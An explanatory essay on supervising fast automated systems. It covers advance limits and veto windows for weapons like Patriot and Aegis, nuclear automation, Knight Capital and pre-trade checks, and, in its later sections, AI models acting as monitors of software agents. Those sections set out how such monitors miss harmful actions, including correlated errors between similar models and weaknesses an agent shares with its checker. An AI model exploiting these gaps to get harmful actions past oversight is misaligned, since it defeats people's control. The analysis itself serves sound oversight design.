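How far an advance limit can be trusted depends largely on how long it has to last. If the chance that a civilian vehicle enters the area is 2 per cent an hour, it is about 0.7 per cent over 20 minutes and nearly 17 per cent over nine hours. Israel's Harpy NG, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars, can circle for nine hours without further instructions. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that the enemy could move a radar next to a school or hospital during that time.

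Short time limits that people renew are a sensible compromise. An officer could look at fresh images every 20 minutes and extend the weapon's permission only if nothing important had changed. If she does this before the old permission runs out, no attack has to wait. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow something similar for targets that people chose during planning, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing has happened to make the attack unlawful.

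A limit on quantity also reduces the harm from changes that nobody predicted. If a fault in the payment network made every foreign purchase look like theft, the bank's program would freeze the wrong cards, but a cap would stop it at 500 a day.

### Ships that can fire by themselves

The case for setting limits in advance is strongest where waiting for approval would defeat the system's purpose, which is also why the American rules exempt many defensive weapons from extra review. Suppose a missile flies just above the waves at 300 metres a second and a ship first detects it 24 kilometres away. The crew has 80 seconds before it hits. If five missiles arrive together and an officer needs 20 seconds to judge each one, she needs 100 seconds to judge them all, which is too long even without counting the time the ship needs to shoot.

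American warships use the Aegis combat system, which can track and engage more than 100 targets at once and has four levels of autonomy. Before a threat appears, the commander chooses "doctrines", sets of conditions that determine which level applies to which kind of target. The levels range from an officer deciding on each launch to Aegis firing at whatever meets the conditions unless someone stops it. Davidovic explains that the commander can mix the levels according to the likely threats and the ship's location. The commander might, for example, allow automatic fire at fast, low objects heading for the ship but require a decision about anything that flies like an airliner.

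### Patriot in 2003

The American army's Patriot system, which shoots down missiles from the ground, shows how such arrangements can fail. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work* reports that a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado, and two days later another battery locked on to an American F-16 without firing. A week after that, a Patriot hit a US Navy F/A-18.

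The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic signal asking the object to identify itself and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. A person approved the shot, which suggests that requiring approval would not have been enough to prevent it.

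The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry's findings. The battery's computer used criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, but the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery could have asked for a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded those codes. Training had taught the battery's crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

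The inquiry also blamed the battery's "autonomous" operation, meaning the crew's limited contact with headquarters rather than a machine acting alone. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked a wider picture of the sky that would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado.

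U.S. Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty equipment and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The board found that the identification equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in exercises, and that air defence units shared too little information. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were better suited to heavy missile attacks than to airspace with many friendly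 aircraft.

A limit that is safe in one war can be dangerous in the next, even if the machine hasn't changed, because the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles can differ. If one friendly sortie in 10,000 met the criteria for a missile, 41,000 sorties would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. In a war with 4,000 friendly sorties and 900 enemy missiles, the same criteria would produce fewer than one false alarm alongside 900 real ones.

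The proposed remedies included both kinds of supervision. The board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's main actions, and an army briefing recommended running the batteries manually, as Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported. The board also proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the briefing suggested marking out safe areas for them. These limits are set in advance, so they take no time when a target appears. More manual control would have helped the Tornado only if the Patriot crew had waited longer or known more than the computer did. The foreword to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, by an army psychologist who worked on the problem afterwards, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

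### The first half hour in a nuclear plant

Nuclear design rules account for human reaction time. When sensors detect a dangerous fault, the protection system drops control rods into the reactor within seconds and starts emergency cooling pumps without waiting for an operator's approval. German rules required plants to cope with the accidents they were designed for without any operator action in the first 30 minutes. Britain's regulator similarly expects automatic protection against faults that develop quickly, typically in less than half an hour.

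American practice relies less on the 30-minute rule than on comparing the time available for each manual action with the time operators need. Suppose operators need two minutes to notice a fault, eight to diagnose it and five to open the right valve, and that damage begins after 20 minutes. Designers could leave the valve to the operators if tests with real crews confirmed the 15-minute total and the regulator considered the five-minute margin large enough. Under a strict 30-minute rule, designers would have to automate the valve.

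The half hour also gives operators time to think before they interfere. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the flow of water a few minutes later, and part of the core melted.

Automation is easier to accept in nuclear reactors than in air defence because a false alarm usually does much less harm. Shutting down a healthy reactor costs the owner electricity sales, while firing at a friendly Tornado jet can kill its crew. Designers can therefore set a reactor's limits so that it shuts down at the slightest sign of a fault, but a missile battery's limits must guard against both firing at friendly aircraft and failing to fire at real threats.

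### Drones that finish the approach

In many Ukrainian attack drones, the operator finds a target on a video screen and locks on to it, and the drone's software then steers the last stretch by itself. This is called terminal guidance, and it matters because jamming often cuts the radio link just as the drone nears its target. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, fully autonomous weapons remain rare in Ukraine, and most autonomy helps drones steer, resist jamming or avoid collisions rather than choose targets.

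The best-known hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from between 10 and 20 per cent to about 70 or 80. An increase from 15 to 75 per cent would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from nearly seven to fewer than one and a half. The figures are broad estimates, not results from a published trial, and developers and military users have reasons to prefer high ones. They also don't separate the effect of the software from that of easier targets or better crews.

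Even if the true gain is only half as large, it was achieved with a person still choosing the target. There is also little time for the situation to change. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. Someone could still walk into its path, and the operator might be unable to call it off, but the risk is far smaller than over the Harpy's nine hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini count missiles that lock on to a target chosen by a person among the weapons with the most human control.

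Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptors act immediately under preset rules. That is plausible when the targets are uncrewed, but the article includes no hit rates or error counts to support it.

### When a veto window is long enough

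A veto window works only if it is longer than the time a person needs to notice the decision, understand it and act, plus any time the machine needs to stop.

At the bank, a clerk might take 20 seconds to notice an alert, 30 to read the case and five to object, which is well within the two-minute window. When she is busy, a queue can use up the remaining 65 seconds. Her average time can also be misleading. If easy cases take her ten seconds and doubtful ones three minutes, the window is long enough only for the easy cases, which hardly need review.

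The window also has to be long enough for useful information to arrive. The Patriot crew had time to press a button within a minute, but apparently not to find out through a radio relay what else was flying. A short window can leave people with little to go on besides the machine's assessment, which may be why a 30-second veto did not prevent extra strikes on friendly targets in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

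When a machine acts within a fraction of a second, no one can veto its first action, but a supervisor can still prevent later ones. If a faulty interceptor system fires every two seconds and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to shut it down, it will fire about ten shots before it stops. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the shots hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore accept a veto as the only human control over defences against objects, but not, as a rule, over offensive weapons, which may become too fast for anyone to supervise effectively. They add that automation bias gets worse when a person's only task is to override the system.

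Testing can weaken a veto too. Davidovic points out that when operators wrongly distrust a weapon's software in trials, developers change the display or the training until the operators accept its advice. This makes the whole system more accurate in the trials but may also leave operators less ready to object when the software makes a new kind of mistake.

### Decisions that people can undo

Reviewing decisions afterwards avoids the problem of the short window, if the reviewer can undo them. If the bank's program freezes 500 cards a day and 1 per cent of the freezes are wrong, five customers go without a card until the clerk reaches their cases. Prior approval would spare them some trouble, but it would also delay 495 correct freezes while thieves keep using the cards. Review afterwards is the better choice here, especially if the clerk reviews the cases within an hour or two.

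Many decisions can be undone only for a while. If the program sends a payment to a thief, the bank may be able to recover the money until he withdraws it. If he does so within an hour, a review that afternoon is too late to recover it.

Designers can sometimes give people longer to undo a decision. A coding agent that moves deleted files to a bin for 30 days can work at full speed, and a developer can restore any file she still needs. A bank that holds every large payment for a day also gains time to catch mistakes, but the recipient gets the money a day later.

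When a decision is irreversible, the checks that protect the people affected have to come before it takes effect, through limits set in advance, an approval, or a veto window long enough for someone to intervene. The inquiries into the missile strike on the Tornado were worthwhile because they could improve the rules for later crews, but they could do nothing for the two men on board.

### Where the delay goes

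Setting limits in advance moves much of the work of supervision to an earlier stage. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. That would delay deployment but reveal unsuitable designs while they are cheaper to change. Patriot offers some support for this. The Defense Science Board expected the system's gradual merger with a better-connected successor to last until about 2015, and lawmakers asked the army for test results showing that its fixes worked and for yearly updates until it had solved the problem.

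Some limits can't be set when a system is designed. Patriot's designers could not know which missiles Iraq would have in 2003 or where British pilots would fly, so someone needed to adapt the criteria and the air routes shortly before the war. Skipping that step saved planning time but left the crew a minute to deal with conditions the criteria didn't fit.

Whether advance limits save staff time depends on how many decisions they cover. Suppose the bank's lawyers and engineers spend 200 hours writing and testing the limits for card freezes. At 30 seconds per approval, the clerk could judge 24,000 freezes in that time. A program that freezes 500 cards a day reaches that number in 48 days, while one that freezes 20 a day takes more than three years.

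Renewing the limits also takes staff time. If checking them against new kinds of fraud takes 20 hours a month, the busy program still saves a lot of time, because approving its 15,000 monthly freezes would take 125 hours. The quiet program makes only 600 freezes a month, which the clerk could approve in five hours. Advance limits would take more staff time than they save in that program, so the bank would have to justify them by the money it saves when freezes take effect at once. The bank would also still need the clerk to handle cases outside the limits, which would wait for her as before.

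## Supervision carried out by machines

An automated supervisor could first check the cases that fall outside the bank's limits and pass the clerk only the doubtful ones. The simplest supervisors of this kind compare each action with fixed rules, and stockbrokers and fighter pilots have relied on them for more than a decade. Newer ones use an AI model to judge actions that no fixed rule covers. A fixed rule can take less than a millionth of a second to apply and an AI model may need a second, but both are much faster than a person.

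### A check on every order

A trading program can send more than 1,000 orders a second, too many for anyone to approve one by one. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market-access rule. It requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Some brokers had been letting customers trade with no checks, and one estimate that the SEC cites put this "naked access" at 38 per cent of daily American share volume.

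The checks are simple comparisons. The table shows the main ones, with invented examples except for the second, which adapts one of the SEC's.

| What the software compares | An order it would reject |
|---|---|
| The total value of a customer's orders with a credit limit | An order for $200,000 from a customer who has already placed orders for $900,000 and has a $1 million limit |
| The price with the current market price | An order to buy at $2,000 a share when the price is $2 |
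| The size with a maximum | An order for a million shares from a customer who usually buys a thousand |
| The order with the customer's recent ones | The fiftieth identical order in one second |
| The share with a list of restrictions | An order for a share in which the exchange has halted trading |

Several checks are necessary because each misses errors that another catches. In the SEC's example, someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 types 2 shares at $2,000 by mistake. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a credit limit would let the mistake through, but a price check would stop it.

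Fixed rules also reject good orders. The SEC lets a broker split a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 for each of five exchanges. The check on each exchange then doesn't need data about the customer's orders on the others, but it rejects an order that takes the customer over $200,000 there, even if the other $800,000 is unused.

People still choose the limits, as they do for the bank's card freezes. The broker must keep control of the checks and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Setting up the checks also delays deployment somewhat. The SEC estimated that a broker would need about three months to build a system from scratch, or two weeks to upgrade an existing one.

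### How long the check takes

The only figures for how long a pre-trade check takes appear to come from companies that sell the service. WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE* quotes one supplier's claim that its hardware does the calculations in under half a microsecond (millionth of a second), 50 to 100 times faster than software. In A-Team Insight's *Lime Brokerage Rolls LimeDirect Pre-Trade Risk; Minimises Latency, Shuns FPGA Technology*, a broker claims that its service adds less than a quarter of a microsecond in each direction.

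Even if the true figure were ten times the first supplier's, a check would take five microseconds, compared with 30 seconds for the bank's clerk. But traders compete with other machines. Equipment makers cited in *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets* (2022) report that simple trading systems take a couple of microseconds to receive market data and send an order. A check lasting half a microsecond would add about a quarter to that time. The fastest time on record is 13.9 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models. With a 250-nanosecond check, that system would take about 19 times as long to respond.

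The slowdown argument therefore applies to automated supervisors too, on a much smaller scale, and some firms have acted on it. For *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 trading firms, brokers, exchanges and suppliers. The paper reports that most of the trading firms that had built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies to save time.

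Brokers face similar pressure, because faster checks can attract customers who care about speed. An exchange can remove that incentive by running the same checks on every order, which delays all its traders equally. The SEC nevertheless made brokers responsible for the checks, although it lets them use an exchange's checks as part of their own system.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of American share trading, lost control of one of its programs on 1 August 2012, about a year after Rule 15c3-5 began to apply. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

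The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician had copied new code to only seven of its eight servers, and the eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders activated that old code. It no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders.

Knight Capital made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

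People had several chances to stop the program. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw large holdings building up in one account. Their monitoring screen gave no alarms, didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there as well.

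Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, the company held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. These positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million might have stopped the program within about a second. The account also held positions from other sources, so the block could have interrupted some legitimate trading, but that would have cost far less than $460 million.

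At half a microsecond per order, the check would have added only two seconds in total across 4 million orders. The SEC also thought a second technician could have prevented the episode by double-checking the installation. That review would have delayed deployment slightly without slowing the orders themselves.

### A jet that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious after a hard turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent them. It supervises a human pilot, but a similar system could supervise an autopilot.

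Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares it with a stored terrain map. As long as the escape path clears the ground by a safe margin, the pilot can fly as low or dive as steeply as the mission requires. When the margin is about to disappear, the system takes control, rolls the jet upright and pulls up. The pilot doesn't have to act but can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

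Waiting until the last moment helps an automatic collision-avoidance system avoid needless interventions. For example, a pilot attacking a ground target dives on purpose and normally pulls out in time. Air Combat Command, which manages the US Air Force's fighters, lists as one design rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

A supervisor that reacts faster can wait for better evidence before it intervenes, so it needn't raise as many false alarms. Suppose a jet is losing 150 metres of height a second and its pilot needs two seconds to react to a warning. The warning must sound at least 300 metres above the point at which an automatic system could begin the same pull-up. Many pilots in ordinary dives would therefore hear it while they still had time to pull out as planned.

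In its first save, in 2014, the system pulled a jet out of a steep attack "at the very last possible second", an official told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes another case, in which the pilot, a trainee from an allied country, had lost consciousness, so nobody on board could have approved the manoeuvre or responded to a warning.

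Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents by late 2024. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain. If so, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. Both organisations helped develop the system, and a count of saves doesn't show how many crashes it failed to prevent or how often it interrupted a safe manoeuvre. Still, the rescue of an unconscious pilot is strong evidence that the system can prevent a crash, because the pilot could not have recovered the aircraft.

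Auto GCAS also makes an unusually easy judgement, because the terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and the right response is nearly always to climb. A Patriot battery's computer had to determine whether an approaching object was a missile or a friendly aircraft, and calculating faster would not have helped it tell the difference.

### AI models as checkers

Fixed rules are less useful when an action's harm depends on its purpose. A coding agent that deletes a folder may be removing temporary files or destroying a month's work, and the command can look the same in both cases. An AI model can compare the command with what the user asked for.

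Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent proposes to delete a folder of old photographs. The software that carries out the agent's commands holds the deletion and checks it against fixed rules. These might allow any command that only reads a file and block any that accesses the company's customer database. The deletion fits neither rule, so the software sends it to a second AI model, along with the user's request. That model can allow the deletion, block it, or send it to a person as an ordinary permission prompt. If it blocks the deletion, the agent might move the photographs to cheaper storage instead.

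Hsu and colleagues describe similar arrangements in banking. An agent reviews alerts about suspicious trades, closes the minor ones and records its reasons. It sends an alert to a person if the pattern is unfamiliar or the trade involves a restricted security. For card fraud, where decisions must be made within milliseconds, they describe a model that approves or declines payments by itself while other software blocks anything outside preset rules.

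The second AI model adds more delay than a fixed rule. *Exstill* cites an experiment by Kang and colleagues (2025) in which a medium-sized language model took 0.71 to 1.30 seconds per decision in a simulated trading market. A checker of similar size might take about as long, depending on its hardware and how much it has to read and write. That would be 23 to 42 times faster than the bank's clerk, but millions of times slower than a pre-trade check on a share order.

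A delay of one second per action is tolerable for most software agents. If an agent takes 200 actions to finish a job and the checker adds one second to each, the job takes 200 seconds longer. If fixed rules immediately clear 180 harmless actions, the delay falls to 20 seconds. The company can also run many copies of the checker at once, so a busy period needn't create a queue.

A larger model might judge better but take longer. In Kang and colleagues' market, faster models earned more even when their decisions were somewhat worse. A checker's designer can't assume that speed is worth worse decisions, because a harmful action that gets through may do much more damage than a second's delay.

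### Ten harmful actions in ten thousand

The amount of work an automated checker leaves for people depends mainly on how many false alarms it raises. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the checker misses 10 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. People then have to review about 109 flagged actions, of which about 100 are harmless.

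Suppose an automated checker reviews 10,000 actions, ten of which are harmful. It flags nine of the harmful actions and about 100 of the 9,990 good ones. People therefore receive about 109 cases, of which only nine, or about 8 per cent, are harmful. Although the checker is right about 99 per cent of all actions, most of its warnings are false because harmful actions are so rare.

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Good actions wrongly flagged | Cases sent to people | Harmful cases among them |
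|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 509 | 9 |
| 10 | 1% | 109 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 1% | 101 | About 1 |

The checker still saves a great deal of review time. At 30 seconds a case, a person would need more than 83 hours to review all 10,000 actions, but only 55 minutes to review the 109 flagged ones. If the actions are spread over an eight-hour day, reviewing them all takes at least 11 people, and the queues would still be long. With the checker, one reviewer is busy about 11 per cent of the time, and the queueing formula for a single reviewer gives a mean delay of 34 seconds for the flagged cases, while the other 9,891 actions wait only for the checker.

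The people who review the flagged cases will miss some of the harmful ones. If they catch 60 per cent, an average of 3.6 of the nine get through, plus the one that the checker missed, for a total of 4.6. People who reviewed all 10,000 actions and also caught 60 per cent would let four through. Using the checker therefore saves over 82 hours of work but slightly increases the number of harmful actions that get through. In practice it would probably reduce that number too, since few people could stay alert through 10,000 reviews.

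But reviewers who see 100 false alarms for every nine real ones can also learn to click "approve". The problem gets worse as agents improve. In the table's last row, the agent is ten times safer, but reviewers still receive almost as many cases, and only about one in 101 is harmful. To keep the reviewers' attention, the company would have to reduce false alarms as the agent improves.

A low false-alarm rate per action can still make a false alarm likely over a whole job. If an agent takes 100 actions and the checker has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. A developer who left the agent working overnight would often find in the morning that it had stopped to wait for her. If the rate per action were 0.1 per cent, the chance of a false alarm during the job would be under 10 per cent. A supplier that publishes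 only its checker's catch rate therefore omits the figure that matters most for speed.

The checker doesn't remove the limit on throughput either. If the company's agents take a million actions a day instead of 10,000, the same checker sends people 10,900 cases a day, which would take 91 hours to review. The checker lets each reviewer cover about 92 times as many actions, but a company can multiply its agents by more than that. Reid and colleagues warn that in systems with many agents, oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene.

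### What nobody foresaw

A fixed rule catches only what its designers thought to measure. Knight had a price check that stopped orders more than 9.5 per cent away from the market price. But prices could still move a long way in smaller steps, and the check didn't apply to the 212 orders that caused the trouble, because Knight had received them before the market opened. One exchange told the Chicago Fed's researchers that it could detect a runaway program that moved prices sharply but not one that built up a position slowly.

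A broad cap, like the bank's on card freezes, can limit the harm from such faults. According to the SEC, Knight tended to respond more narrowly. After its computers lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by trading on test data, it made changes to prevent that mistake but didn't consider whether its checks would stop bad orders from other causes.

However, a broad limit may act late. *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (Clark and Ranjan, 2012) describes a firm that deployed altered code in 2010 and lost a substantial amount in two minutes. The firm's own software detected the problem only after the firm had used 104 per cent of its daily margin, the money that backs its trades.

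AI models can recognise some dangers that no one listed beforehand, which is the main reason to add them despite the extra second they take. They also make errors that a fixed rule wouldn't. A cap of 500 card freezes a day stops the 501st every time, but an AI model may judge the same action differently when the request is worded differently. It is sensible to use fixed rules for the limits that must never fail and an AI model for the cases within those limits.

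### Similar models, similar mistakes

Adding a second AI checker seems an easy way to catch what the first one misses. If each checker misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of harmful actions get past both.

Two checking models may well make related mistakes, especially if the same company trained both on much the same data. If the first misses 100 of 1,000 harmful actions and the second catches only 40 of those, 6 per cent get through, instead of the 1 per cent expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Using two checkers also raises more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1 per cent of good actions and these errors are unrelated, nearly 2 per cent of good actions go to people for review. A second checker could therefore almost double the reviewers' work and catch much less than its owner expected.

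An agent and its checker can also share a weakness. If both misread an instruction in the same way, the checker will approve the agent's mistake. Using a checker model from another company may help, but it is safer to add a check that doesn't depend on any model's reading of the instruction, such as a limit on the number of deleted files.

Shared software creates a related problem. Hsu and colleagues report that banks increasingly build many agents on one internal platform. Blocking forbidden actions in the platform itself protects all of them at once. But while one careless reviewer on a human team misses some cases, a fault in the platform, such as a template that gives agents too much access, may leave every agent with the same gap in its supervision until someone finds it.

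### Supervising the checker

A checker can be wrong for months without anyone noticing. Knight's staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied with Rule 15c3-5, but never considered what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, continues to find such gaps. The 2026 findings in its *Market Access Rule* include firms that let an exchange set their financial limits without their input, and firms that kept no record of their annual review. FINRA has also found brokers that wrongly exempted certain types of order from their price checks.

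Repairs can introduce new faults. One trading firm told Chicago Fed researchers that it had lost control of a program twice, the second time because the fix for the first incident had introduced a bug.

If every checker needs a supervisor, that supervisor may need one too. But people can supervise a checker without holding up individual decisions, by testing it before use and reviewing it weekly.

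Reviewing the actions that the checker allowed is a poor way to find its misses. In the worked example, only one of the 9,891 allowed actions is harmful, so a random sample of 200 has about a 2 per cent chance of containing it. Planted errors, which can measure the bank clerk's catch rate, are more informative here too. A company could run 200 harmful test actions past the checker in an isolated copy of its system, where they can do no damage. If the checker misses 20, its true miss rate for harmful actions like these is probably between 6 and 15 per cent.

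That result can go out of date. According to Reid and colleagues, some methods of supervising AI rely on properties of current models that later models may not have. A company should therefore repeat the test when it changes either the agent or the checker. Under Hsu and colleagues' proposal, a new model, a new tool or a weakened control could cancel or narrow earlier assurances about an agent until someone retested it.

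People can also supervise just the checker's most drastic actions. Clark and Ranjan describe a broker whose supervisory software automatically orders the sale of a customer's holdings when the customer breaches a limit. The software holds the order briefly so that staff can stop it. Staff have this veto only in the rare cases where a mistake would badly hurt a customer.

### Where the law requires a person

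An AI checker can't replace a person where the law specifically requires one. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires two people to check biometric matches, and an AI model does not count as either of them, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

Under Rule 15c3-5, by contrast, the SEC requires automatic checks before each order because people would be too slow, and makes people responsible for the limits, the reviews and the annual certificate. This can keep someone accountable without making every decision wait for human approval. It suits share orders because most of the dangers can be expressed as numbers, but it is harder to set a numerical limit for judging whether a blurred face belongs to a missing person.

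Even then, a checker could reduce the number of cases that people have to confirm. Suppose a camera system produces 1,000 possible matches a day and two people each spend 30 seconds on every match. That takes almost 17 hours of staff time. If an AI model discards the 600 weakest matches, the remaining 400 take less than seven hours. Nobody acts on the discarded matches, so the double check doesn't apply to them, but the missing person could be among them.
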